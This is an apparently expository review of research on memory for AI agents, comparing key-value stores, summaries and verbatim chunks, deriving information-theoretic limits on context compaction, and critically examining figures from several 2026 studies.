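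Zahn and Chana tested lookup on up to 10,000 invented facts about the binding strength between numbered compounds and numbered targets. The Knowledge Objects gave the right answer every time. Sonnet 4.5 with all the facts in its prompt made only rare mistakes until the prompt exceeded its 200,000-token window at 8,000 facts. Embedding search, which passed the top five matches to the model, also scored 100% at every size. Exact keys were therefore no more accurate than embedding search on facts that differ clearly from one another.

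Keys did better than embedding search on near-identical facts. Zahn and Chana wrote 40 sentences in ten groups of four. The sentences in a group might all say that the cancer drug Erlotinib inhibits the protein EGFR, and differ only in the trial's year and phase and in the concentration needed. Embedding search put the right sentence first 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random. With keys, the figure was 100%.

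That 100% came from an embedding search followed by rescoring, not from the SHA-256 lookup. The search fetched candidates, and the program then added 0.5 to each candidate's score for every key it shared with the question. Under the formula above, the sentences in that example would all have the same address unless the predicate also named the trial. Exact keys separate similar facts only if the keys include the detail that distinguishes them.

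The 20% figure also counts only the top-ranked sentence. An agent that read the top five matches would probably see all four sentences. Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes when Zahn and Chana put 1,000 near-identical facts in its prompt, so it could probably have picked the right one. Embedding search on its own would be a bigger problem if a store held dozens of near-copies of each fact.

Using keys on every question slightly lowered the quality score on a standard benchmark of scientific search, from 0.645 to 0.619. Zahn and Chana therefore switch to keys only when the fetched entries are very similar to each other, with an average cosine above 0.85. This rule separated near-identical facts, which averaged 0.90, cleanly from the scientific texts, which averaged 0.47.

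Average similarity seems to be less useful for judging how well a whole store is working. Zahn and colleagues found that a different kind of memory, which blends facts in a single matrix of numbers, fails sooner when the facts are more alike. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether average similarity could warn of failure in 805 saved memories from 13 methods that store text. It did not predict falling accuracy, though only seven series of saved memories allowed that comparison.

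Unusual phrasing is a more ordinary problem. Haiku found the right subject and predicate every time when the facts were in clinical abstracts, chat messages or text full of pronouns, but only 80% of the time when Zahn and Chana reworded the questions. For example, a question about the "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" could miss an entry stored under "Ki for EGFR inhibition", although both refer to the same measurement. A list of synonyms would help with this, but questions that nobody foresaw are harder to handle. One of the paper's example entries is (caching_technology, vetoed, Redis). A programmer who later asks whether the Redis software is allowed has not mentioned caching or a veto, so the lookup could miss the entry.

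### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require the agent to find one fact before it can look for another. Zahn and Chana wrote 19 such questions about a set of 500 drug facts, for example about the potency of the drug that inhibits two named proteins. The system with Knowledge Objects answered 15 correctly (78.9%). The same kind of model answered 6 correctly (31.6%) with all 500 facts in its prompt, and none without any facts.

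A gap of nine questions out of 19 is unlikely to be luck, but the two systems may not have had the same help. The system with Knowledge Objects split each question into steps, and Zahn and Chana attribute its four errors to bad splits. If the other system answered in one step, some of the gap comes from the splitting. Five hundred facts take only about 14,000 tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 had no trouble finding single facts among thousands.

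The test must have used some search besides the hashed key. To find the drug that inhibits two proteins, the program has to search by value, because the drug is the subject it is looking for. Because the other system had every fact in its prompt, this result does not show how a store compares with a summary.

### 2,000 facts in a 3,000-character summary

The paper compares the store with summaries in two kinds of test. One follows a set of project rules through repeated compaction, and the other measures recall of plain facts. For the recall test, Zahn and Chana had Claude summarize 2,000 entries from their drug collection, reducing about 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a compression ratio of 36.7. They then tested recall on 20 randomly chosen facts.

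| Memory | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Knowledge Objects | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Zahn and Chana conclude that compaction destroys 60% of the facts, but their test is too small to support such a precise figure. Eight correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 22% and 61%, and they acknowledge that the experiment used a single random seed.

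The 40% is also implausibly high. If it held for the whole collection, the summary would contain 800 facts in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. A value such as 47.3 takes four characters even without the compound or the target. In a shorthand like "42,17,47.3;", which leaves out the type of measurement, only about 270 facts would fit, or 14% of the total. If the summary held 14% of the facts, the chance that it contained the answers to eight or more of 20 random questions would be about 0.3%. Perhaps the summary was longer than reported, or the questions weren't a fair sample of the facts.

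Zahn and Chana repeated the experiment with four models at lower compression ratios, and those results do not fit the 40% either:

| Compression ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no summary) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5 got nothing right at compression ratios of 5, 10 and 20, yet Claude, oddly, got 40% right at 36.7. GPT-5.4 scored 0% with a summary half as long as the original and 20% with one a fifth as long. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 questions per cell, so some of this variation is noise. How each model happened to write its summary probably mattered as well as the length. Opus kept 80% of the facts at a ratio of 2, while the other three kept 25% or less.

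The store's 100% score has a different weakness. The facts were invented in tabular form, with one value for each subject and predicate, and went into the database that way. No model had to find them in a conversation, decide which ones mattered or choose names for the predicates. The questions were about exactly the subject-predicate pairs that served as keys. Any working database should score 100% under these conditions. Zahn and colleagues describe facts that arrive already structured as a best case for their design.

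The paper's tests of naming and phrasing suggest that lookups could often fail. If an extractor picked the expected name 70% of the time and the parser handled 80% of awkwardly worded questions, only 56% of such questions would reach the right entry, assuming the two failures are independent. This estimate leaves out facts that the extractor never wrote down. A controlled vocabulary, or an embedding search as a fallback, would prevent some of the failed lookups. Measuring the true rate would require a test on real conversations.

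The store was also more than 60 times as large as the summary, taking up some 200,000 bytes at about 100 bytes per entry. Stores are partly meant to be large, since disk space costs almost nothing and the model reads only one entry at a time. But this means that the experiment compared a memory that kept everything with one that had to discard nearly everything.

Given these objections, the 40% and 60% figures are not worth quoting as estimates of what compaction does. The general result holds up better. All four models lost most of the facts by a ratio of 5, and none kept more than 15% at ratios of 10 and above. A summary of a few thousand characters is bound to lose most of a list of unrelated numbers, but a database outside the prompt can keep them.

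In all 12 cases where the fact was missing, Claude said that it did not have the information rather than giving a wrong answer, which is a small point in the summary's favour. Twelve cases are too few to show that Claude will always do so, and when a similar fact was missing in the MemAgent experiments, the trained model gave another company's city.

In the paper's scaling test, plain embedding search over the same kind of collection answered every question correctly at 2,000 facts without hashed keys. Keeping all the facts and looking them up was enough to beat the summary, so the experiment also doesn't show that facts have to be in subject-predicate form to be preserved.

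## What a memory of fixed size can keep for questions not yet asked

Claude could not have fitted 2,000 unrelated facts into a 3,000-character summary, however well it wrote. A counting argument gives the smallest memory that could hold the answers to a given number of questions. The argument applies to anything an agent writes before it sees the question, including both key-value stores and summaries.

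### The counting bound

Suppose an agent reads the records of 10,000 customers, writes a memory, and loses the records. It must then say whether one customer, chosen at random, has paid. Each customer is equally likely to have paid or not, independently of the others.

If the agent must never be wrong, its memory needs 10,000 bits, one for each yes-or-no answer. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible lists of answers, and no two can share a memory, because the agent would then give the same reply to a question on which they differ and be wrong for one of them.

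The memory can be smaller if some mistakes are acceptable. Suppose the agent would get 500 of the 10,000 questions wrong. Someone with the memory and a list of those 500 questions could recover every true answer by asking the agent all the questions and reversing its replies to the ones on the list. The memory and the list must therefore total at least 10,000 bits. There are about 2<sup>2,860</sup> ways to pick 500 questions out of 10,000, so the list takes about 2,860 bits and the memory must hold at least about 7,140.

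Binary entropy, *H*, gives the cost of such a list per question for any error rate *e*:

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*)

*H* is 0 for an agent that is never wrong and 1 for an agent that flips a coin. At an error rate of 5% it is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or 0.286. For *n* questions, a memory of *B* bits must satisfy:

*B* ≥ *n*(1 − *H*(*e*))

With *n* = 10,000 and *e* = 0.05, this comes to 10,000 × 0.714, or about 7,100 bits.

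Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove this bound for ordinary memories in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, before turning to quantum ones. They also show that the bound is nearly exact, since for 10,000 questions some memory comes within about 100 bits of it. To build such a memory, the writer and the reader agree beforehand on a set of possible answer sheets, and the memory records only which sheet is closest to the correct answers.

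The error rate can differ between questions. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives the general version, in which the memory needs at least the sum of 1 − *H*(*e*) over all questions, where *e* is the error rate for each question. An agent can therefore be very reliable on some questions if it accepts worse answers on others.

### What fits in 500 tokens

English is predictable, so each token carries less information than its length suggests. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used language models to measure how much information each token adds beyond what the preceding text predicts, and found 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At that rate a 500-token summary carries about 1,850 bits, roughly a quarter of the bits needed for the 10,000 customers at 5% error.

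| Error rate | Bits needed for 10,000 questions | Tokens of ordinary English |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 7,100 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 5,300 | 1,400 |
| 25% | 1,900 | 510 |
| 50% (coin flips) | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the best possible 500-token memory would thus be wrong about a quarter of the time. If the memory were instead a summary that stated as many answers as would fit, it would hold 1,850 of them. The agent would have to guess the rest by coin flip, and would be wrong 41% of the time overall.

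Normal prose averages 3.7 bits per token, but other strings can hold more. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token could in principle carry 17.6 bits, so 500 arbitrary tokens could carry 8,800 bits, enough for the customers at 5% error. The result would look like gibberish, and the model would have to decode it. Much of the information in a readable summary is in its phrasing and in details nobody will ask about, so 1,850 bits overestimates what it can keep for later questions.

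### Why real conversations are easier

Real questions are rarely independent. Someone could ask Ruth's agent 365 questions of the form "is the dinner on 1 January?", one for each day of the year, and a single date, which takes less than 9 bits to store, would answer them all. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) conclude more generally in *What to Keep, What to Forget* that repetitive prose compresses well but exact retrieval compresses badly. The binding strengths in Zahn and Chana's experiment were close to the worst case for compression, because no value could be worked out from the others.

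Some questions also have the same answer most of the time. If 95% of customers have paid, an agent with no memory can answer yes whenever it is asked whether a customer has paid, and it will be wrong only 5% of the time.

The largest savings in memory come from predicting which questions will arrive. Suppose that 90% of the questions concern 1,000 important customers. A memory of 1,000 bits can hold those answers exactly. The agent guesses at random on the other 10% and gets half of them wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. When all the questions were equally likely, it needed 7,100 bits for the same error rate, about seven times as many. The 1,000 bits would fit in a 500-token summary.

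The saving depends on guessing correctly which questions will be asked. If the agent keeps the same 1,000 answers and the questions turn out to be spread evenly, it gets 45% of them wrong. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that later questions often depend on details that seem minor at the time, such as exact values, negations, rejected options and timestamps. Ruth's $400 deposit was one such detail.

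Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate how much extra memory an agent needs when it doesn't know the question in advance. Their estimate is the entropy of the question, the number of bits needed to identify which question arrived. This is far too low when the questions are independent. With 10,000 equally likely questions, the entropy is about 13 bits, but an agent that knows which customer the question concerns needs to keep only one bit, while an agent that doesn't know needs about 7,100.

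### What changes with a store

A key-value store avoids this limit only because its total size can grow while the part the model reads stays small. At about 100 bytes each, 10,000 of Zahn and Chana's entries would fill a megabyte, or 8 million bits, more than a thousand times the bound.

Guo and Li (2026) make a similar point in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* about the facts a model memorises in training. The capacity a model devotes to these facts limits how accurately it can recall them, and a searchable external source removes that limit.

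A store with a size cap is subject to the same bound as a summary. The training method in Memory-R2, for example, penalises a store that grows beyond a set share of the original text. A capped store may do worse than a summary of the same size, since keys and provenance take up space. About nine of Zahn and Chana's entries fit in 7,100 bits.

A cap also forces the agent to guess what later questions will need every time it deletes or merges an entry, whereas without a cap it can keep every entry and decide which ones are relevant when a question arrives.

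### Compaction as a game

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, published in August, turn this situation into a formal game with four steps:

1. An adversary picks the items in the history, such as error messages, decisions or instructions.
2. A function that they call the condenser turns the items into a message of at most *B* tokens.
3. A question arrives. It comes either from a known distribution or from the adversary, who has not seen the message.
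4. A second function, the interpreter, answers from the message and the question alone, and receives a score between 0 and 1.

When an agent writes a summary, the condenser is the request for the summary and the interpreter is the later model call that reads it. Tirmazi and colleagues call this setup the Context Generation Game. In a stricter version, the Context Selection Game, the condenser can only choose which items to keep. Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, fits the first game. Claude Code combines the two by trimming large tool results before it summarises.

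An agent writes its memory before it sees the question because summarising the full history with each question in mind would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes per question.

The main theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues connects the generation game to a standard problem in computer science. Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message without knowing the question. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with a given error rate. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the smallest budget for compaction at the same error rate.

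The proof is short because the two problems are the same, with Alice as the condenser and Bob as the interpreter. The theorem is useful because computer scientists have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question, and those results apply directly here.

For example, a programming agent may have noted which outside packages a project uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so an agent that must always answer correctly needs a memory from which it can recover the exact set the project uses. For 1,000 packages out of a million, that takes at least 10,000 bits, or about 2,700 tokens of ordinary English. Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, compaction does no better here than storing the packages outright.

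They also prove that generation can need less space than selection. Suppose that the history may contain any of 1,024 items, each of which takes 10 bits to name, and that the question will be which ones it contains. A generated message can use one bit per item to record whether it is present, so it never needs more than 1,024 bits. A selection has to name every item it keeps, which takes 10,240 bits if all of them are present. This is a reason to use compact codes, but not prose summaries, which also name items one by one.

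The theorem covers information but not computation. If it proves that a memory needs at least 7,100 bits, no model can manage with fewer. But even if it proves that 7,100 bits are enough, a language model may be unable to write or decode a memory that small.

The proof by Tirmazi and colleagues covers only one compaction, which they call the most favourable case because each further summary can only lose more information. It also does not cover an adversary who reads the memory before choosing the question, such as a user who looks over a summary and asks about something missing from it.

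### A Bloom filter against Anthropic's endpoint

Tirmazi and colleagues used the theorem to measure how close a real compaction service comes to the optimum. They chose set membership, in which every question is whether a given item was on a list, because the best possible error rate is known for any memory size.

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add an item, a program runs several hash functions, each of which turns the item into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program computes its positions again. If any of them holds a 0, the item is certainly not on the list. If they all hold a 1, the item is probably on the list, but other items may have set the same bits.

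Items can be any length, because the filter doesn't store them. With *N* items and *B* bits, a well-tuned filter wrongly accepts a share exp(−(ln 2)<sup>2</sup>*B*/*N*) of the items that were not on the list. If half the questions concern such items, its overall error rate is half of that:

Bloom filter: ½ exp(−(ln 2)<sup>2</sup>*B*/*N*)

Any memory that never misses an item and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) bits per item. Solving for *f* and halving it gives the lowest possible error rate:

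Lower bound: ½ · 2<sup>−*B*/*N*</sup>

With 8 bits per item, the lower bound on the error rate is ½ · 2<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.2%, and the Bloom filter's error rate is ½ exp(−3.84), or about 1.1%. By comparison, the web addresses in the test took about 33 tokens each.

The test used the compaction endpoint of Anthropic's API with Claude Opus 4.8. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 addresses from a public dataset of malicious and ordinary links into the context, about 500,000 tokens in all. They instructed the endpoint to compact the list for questions about whether an address was on it, using whatever representation would give the fewest errors. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others from the same dataset. They ran the test three times with different addresses.

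Each summary was about 1,800 characters long. At 8 bits per character, that is about 14,000 bits, or slightly less than one bit per address.

| Memory | Error rate at about 14,000 bits | Error rate at 120,000 bits (8 per address) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's endpoint | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% | not tested |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% |
| Bloom filter | about 32% | 1.1% |
| Lower bound | about 26% | 0.2% |

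The compaction endpoint did no better than chance. Opus 4.8 was wrong only 2% of the time when it had the whole list in its context, so the errors came from the compaction. The summaries described the collection in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, botnet files and sites about Montreal hockey, and included a plan for guessing. The description could not help, because addresses not on the list came from the same dataset and fit it equally well.

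The model's guessing strategy differed between runs. In one run, it rejected 97% of the addresses that had been on the list, and in another it accepted 48% of the addresses that had not been on it.

The lower bound in the table is not quite a floor, because it assumes that the memory never misses an item. Guo and Li's formula covers memories that do. For a memory that misses a share *m* of the items on the list and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others, the number of bits per item is:

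(1 − *m*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *m*)/*f*) + *m* log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/(1 − *f*))

With no misses, this reduces to log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*). At the size of the endpoint's summaries, the lowest overall error rate is about 22%, with *m* near 14% and *f* near 31%.

Counting 8 bits per character also favors the Bloom filter, because English prose carries only about 1 bit of information per character. The endpoint's summaries therefore held closer to 1,800 bits. By Guo and Li's formula, even a perfect memory of that size would be wrong about 40% of the time, so writing in prose accounts for a good part of the endpoint's shortfall. The endpoint also wrote only about 300 words to summarize 500,000 tokens.

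Tirmazi and colleagues point out that other endpoints, models or prompts might do better. They also don't know whether a language model could decode something like a Bloom filter in its context, and suggest keeping one in a tool outside the prompt. Using a tool is sensible for exact lists, because a program can store 120,000 bits in 15 kilobytes, and an ordinary database of all the addresses would take only a megabyte or two and make no errors.

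### One question now, others later

Lists of web addresses are unusually hard to compress. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested ordinary text. An agent is usually working on a question when it compacts its context, so it is natural to keep whatever that question needs. Yao and colleagues measured how this affects later questions.

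One experiment used 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading test whose questions each draw on several sentences. For each paragraph, it treated the first question as known and the rest as hidden, shortened the paragraph to 25% of its tokens, and had gpt-6-luna judge whether each proposed answer was correct. The baseline deleted sentences at random. This still leaves some of the evidence, so a method has to beat it to show that its choices help.

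One paragraph is about the Russian poet Pushkin. The known question was whether he was a published author with a reputation in literary circles, and selection kept the two sentences that answer it. The hidden question was what was happening to him in 1820. Selection deleted the sentence with the answer, which is that the government was transferring him out of the capital, but random deletion happened to keep it.

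Across all 300 paragraphs, selecting sentences for the known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over random deletion. The difference on hidden questions was −0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The average combines gains on some hidden questions with losses on others. In a version of the test that kept 25% of the sentences, hidden questions that shared an evidence sentence with the known question gained 4.3 points, while the rest lost 2.9 points. The selected text held only 18% of the evidence for the rest, compared with 25% under random deletion.

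Yao and colleagues also tested summaries by two models, qwen3.8-flash and gpt-6.1-sol. Each model wrote a general summary for a reader whose questions were not yet known, and another meant to answer a known question. The last method, LLMLingua-2, is a small model that scores every word without using any question and deletes the lowest-scoring ones.

| What remains at 25% of the tokens | Known question | Hidden questions |
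|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Sentences selected for the known question | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| Words kept by LLMLingua-2 | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| General summary, qwen3.8-flash | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| General summary, gpt-6.1-sol | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Summary for the known question, qwen3.8-flash | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| Summary for the known question, gpt-6.1-sol | 89.2% | 69.1% |

These scores range from about 56%, for rejecting every proposed answer, to about 89%, for reading the whole paragraph. A summary written for the known question therefore did as well on that question as the full text, at a quarter of the length. On hidden questions, summaries by qwen3.8-flash scored 2.9 points lower than random deletion, and those by gpt-6.1-sol did not score detectably higher than it.

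The general summaries did better on hidden questions, beating random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points. They still trailed LLMLingua-2, by 4.5 and 1.3 points. (These differences leave out answers that the reader refused to give in either condition, so they don't quite match the table.)

LLMLingua-2 does well on these paragraphs because English is redundant. It first drops words such as "the" and "of", which a reader can usually fill in. At the same token count, it kept 48% of the content words in the evidence for hidden questions, compared with 26% for random sentences. When Yao and colleagues compared texts that kept equal shares of content words, LLMLingua-2 still led random deletion by 7.3 points, down from 12.5, so its choice of words probably matters too.

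The paragraphs have at most 20 sentences, so they are far shorter than an agent's history, and Yao and colleagues tested summaries only on MultiRC and at one length. Their comparison of the two summarisers also doesn't separate quality from length. The general summaries by gpt-6.1-sol filled 99% of the space, and those by qwen3.8-flash filled 88%. Yao and colleagues had to cut off the end of 74% of the gpt-6.1-sol summaries.

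The ranking changed on records of agents using tools from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an online shop. Yao and colleagues stopped each of 390 records partway through. The known question was which identifier, such as an order number or a payment method, the agent would pass to its next tool. The hidden questions were about the identifiers it would pass in later tool calls.

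| What remains at 25% of the tokens | Accuracy on hidden questions | Needed identifier still present |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 91.0% | 100% |
| Parts selected for the known question | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Words kept by LLMLingua-2 | 48.9% | 52.3% |
| Random parts | 44.9% | 42.4% |

Selecting for the known question now improved results on the hidden questions by 22.3 points, probably because an agent handling one customer's order often needs the same few records again. LLMLingua-2's gain of 4.0 points was too small to distinguish from chance. A reader cannot work out a missing order number from the surrounding words. After selection, gpt-6-luna answered 86% of the hidden questions correctly when the identifier was still in memory and 19% when it was not.

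Selection also beat LLMLingua-2 on articles about clinical trials, by 12.2 points on the hidden questions. The sentences that Yao and colleagues' method selected there for one question held 46% of the evidence for hidden questions that shared none of the first question's evidence sentences, compared with 25% for random deletion. Whether compacting for the current question hurts later ones therefore depends on how much their evidence has in common. An agent that works through one order or one trial report may lose little, but Ruth's agent has no reason to expect two questions in a row about parking.

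## Experiments that change only what is stored

An experimenter can compare extracted facts with the original text fairly by storing each in turn in the same search system and asking the same questions. Researchers have run such tests since 2024. The original text has usually done better, although its lead varies a lot with the set-up.

### Early tests on LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Maharana and colleagues ran such a test when they introduced LoCoMo. They let models search three versions of each conversation: the dialogue itself, a list of "observations" (short statements about the speakers that a model had drawn from the dialogue), and a summary of each session. According to *MemMark* (2026), an observation averages 19 tokens and a session summary 132. A session averages about 610 tokens, about 4.6 times the length of its summary.

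Retrieval improved the answers, especially when it drew on the observations, though the models stayed far behind people. The observations may have worked better partly because turns of dialogue are so short. A turn in LoCoMo averages only about 28 tokens, and one like "Yes, last week!" means little without the turns around it. An observation names the person and makes sense by itself. In later experiments that used longer passages of dialogue, the observations' advantage disappeared.

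In one of two tests on the long version of LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues replaced the stored text with summaries or facts extracted by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Accuracy fell overall. Facts helped consistently only on questions that draw on several sessions, such as how many musical instruments a user owns when they were mentioned in different chats. Wu and colleagues suggest that extraction puts scattered mentions into a uniform format, which makes them easier to find and combine.

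In the other test they left the stored text alone and changed only the keys. Each entry was one round of chat (a user's message and the assistant's reply), and GPT-4o answered from the ten best matches:

| What the search matches against | Evidence found in the top ten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the round | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| Facts extracted from the round | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Key phrases from the round | 39.2% | 48.9% |
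| The text plus the facts | 78.4% | 72.0% |

Adding facts to the key raised accuracy by five points. Using facts alone as the key barely lowered accuracy, because GPT-4o still read the original round after the search found it.

### An's ablation

The most thorough test is by An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, first posted in January and since revised with many more checks. It is an ablation, meaning an experiment that changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. The shared system works in three steps:

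1. A search by embedding and keyword finds 30 candidate entries.
2. A reranker, a small model that reads the question together with each candidate and scores the match, picks the best 15.
3. GPT-4o answers from those 15 entries, and GPT-4o mini marks the answer right or wrong. Its instructions are stricter than LoCoMo's usual ones and count partial answers as wrong.

One run stores verbatim chunks of about 512 characters, or 130 tokens, each marked with its session date. The other stores facts extracted by An's own system, CogCanvas. GPT-4o mini reads 40 turns at a time and writes entries of fixed types, such as decisions, events, relationships and personal attributes, then makes a second pass for anything it missed. Each entry takes 30 to 60 tokens and includes an exact quotation and any expression of time, so the facts also keep some of the original wording.

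| Questions | Number | Verbatim chunks | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LoCoMo, main test** | 699 | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Several pieces of evidence | 282 | 35.5% | 22.3% |
| Time | 321 | 50.2% | 31.2% |
| Outside knowledge | 96 | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| **LoCoMo, single facts** | 841 | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| **LongMemEval-S, all questions** | 500 | 67.4% | 45.4% |
| Single details | 150 | 84.7% | 50.7% |
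| Several sessions | 121 | 62.8% | 34.7% |
| Time | 127 | 50.4% | 36.2% |
| Updated information | 72 | 77.8% | 69.4% |

Facts scored higher only on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, where the agent should decline to answer. Among answerable questions, they came closest on those about updated information, where the gap was six questions and could be due to chance. The gaps were largest on questions about single facts and details, even though a list of facts ought to suit these best.

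The result for several sessions contradicts that of Wu and colleagues, who found that facts helped in that case. The two tests used different extraction instructions and histories of very different lengths, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

A rolling summary scored 5.7% on LoCoMo's 699 questions and 0.9% on those about time. An agent that kept only the last five turns scored 5.0%, and GPT-4o with no memory scored 2.3%. Comparing the summary with chunks or facts is less even than comparing chunks with facts, because the model reads the whole summary instead of searching it. The summary was also short. Judging by what An paid for the answers, the prompts containing it were probably under 1,000 tokens, compared with 2,127 for chunks.

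Keeping the original wording was not enough by itself to beat the facts. A simpler search over undated chunks scored 27.6%. It got 14.0% of the questions about time right, compared with 50.2% for the dated chunks. People in LoCoMo say "yesterday" or "last Tuesday", and a model can turn that into a date only if it has the session's date. On questions that combine several pieces of evidence, the simpler search with a reranker scored 41.1%, compared with 35.5% for the dated chunks.

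### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment has to rule out several less interesting reasons why facts might lose. Chunks are longer, for instance, so 15 of them give GPT-4o nearly twice as much to read as 15 facts. An reran the main LoCoMo test with one thing changed at a time:

| Change | Verbatim chunks | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Up to 60 facts in the prompt, capped at 2,000 tokens | 43.9% | 29.2% |
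| Search by embedding only | 41.8% | 27.5% |
| Facts extracted one whole session at a time | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| Extraction instructions without LoCoMo-like examples | 43.9% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracts | 53.9% | 33.2% |

Giving GPT-4o more facts narrowed the gap by 1.2 points. With Claude models in both roles, the gap grew from 15.9 to 20.7 points, perhaps because a better reader gains more from fuller text. When seven judge models from five companies graded the same answers, the gap was between 13 and 17 points.

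Length matters in another way too. A chunk holds several neighbouring sentences. If Ruth writes that she wants to move the dinner to the 19th and then that Colin's daughter graduates on the 12th, a chunk probably keeps the two together, whereas a store of separate short entries may return only one of them. To measure this, An cut the transcript into verbatim pieces about as long as a fact, made of whole sentences, and had GPT-4o mini answer:

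| What the store holds | Prompt length (tokens) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 1,159 | 26.5% |
| Verbatim sentences | 1,010 | 32.2% |
| Verbatim sentences, more of them | 2,140 | 36.2% |
| Verbatim chunks | 2,127 | 42.8% |

With prompts of equal length, chunks beat sentences by 6.6 points, which is the effect of keeping neighbouring sentences together. Sentences beat facts by the remaining 9.7 points of the gap. Reading more facts barely helped, so most of that difference probably comes from what extraction dropped or reworded.

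A better extractor might throw away less. When An replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the extractor on three of the ten conversations, accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 30.3%. That comparison covered just 185 questions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The newest extractor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, so they don't show that a frontier model of late 2026 would extract as badly.

CogCanvas could also be a poor example of its kind, so An ran Mem0's official package on all 1,540 answerable questions, with GPT-4o as both extractor and reader. Mem0 scored 54.7%, verbatim chunks 69.9%, and the full conversation 74.4%. More than half of the gap between Mem0 and chunks came from questions about time, where Mem0 scored 19.3% and chunks 59.2%. On questions that combine several pieces of evidence, the two scored nearly the same, at 44.3% and 46.5%.

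One of An's own checks found a much smaller gap between facts and chunks than the 15.9 points in the main system. In the plainer set-up built for testing Mem0, with no reranker and GPT-4o mini answering, CogCanvas's facts scored 42.5% on the main 699 questions and chunks scored 47.1%, a gap of 4.6 points. The facts scored 14.5 points higher than in the main system, but the same extractor wrote them both times, so the gain cannot come from a fuller store. An interprets this as a real gap that the full pipeline widens. It could equally mean that the full pipeline handles facts badly. Dates are one possible explanation, since the plainer set-up attached the session's date to every entry, and the chunks had depended heavily on those dates.

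Chunks scored higher in all these versions, by about 5 to 21 points on the same 699 questions. The direction of the result looks solid, but the 15.9-point gap is one value from a wide range.

### Deleting text a little at a time

An argues that accuracy depends on how much of the source survives in the store. To test this, An deleted a random share of the tokens in every chunk and left the rest of the system unchanged. As the share of tokens kept fell in four steps from 100% to 20%, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 35.5%, 23.9%, 14.6% and 9.0%. GPT-4o mini's scores fell almost identically, from 43.5% to 8.4%.

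Random deletion only roughly imitates extraction, because it leaves broken sentences that are hard to search and read, while an extractor writes clean ones and chooses what to leave out. A second version of the test used LLMLingua-2, the word-deleting model that did well on Yao and colleagues' paragraphs, as part of a memory system called SeCom. Accuracy was 47.4% with all the text, 46.9% with three-quarters of it, and 36.9% with half. Dropping the least informative quarter of the words made no difference that An could detect, whereas the first cut in the random test lowered accuracy by eight points. Accuracy therefore depends on which words are deleted as well as how many.

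### Where extracted facts did well

Storing facts worked better than storing chunks in a test that An designed. The test used 50 artificial conversations of 50 turns, with four facts planted near the start of each. One fact was a reminder to "use type hints everywhere" (notes in code about what kind of data each part handles). After 40 turns the program compressed the conversation, and GPT-4o mini then answered questions about the planted facts from the stored memory. Some questions were about a single fact, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained the fact's exact wording. Others required linking facts, such as a constraint and the decision that followed from it.

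| Memory | Exact wording recalled | Questions that link facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling summary | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Verbatim chunks, main system | 91.0% | 24.5% |
| Verbatim chunks, simpler search | 89.5% | 55.5% |
| Extracted facts | 93.0% | 81.0% |

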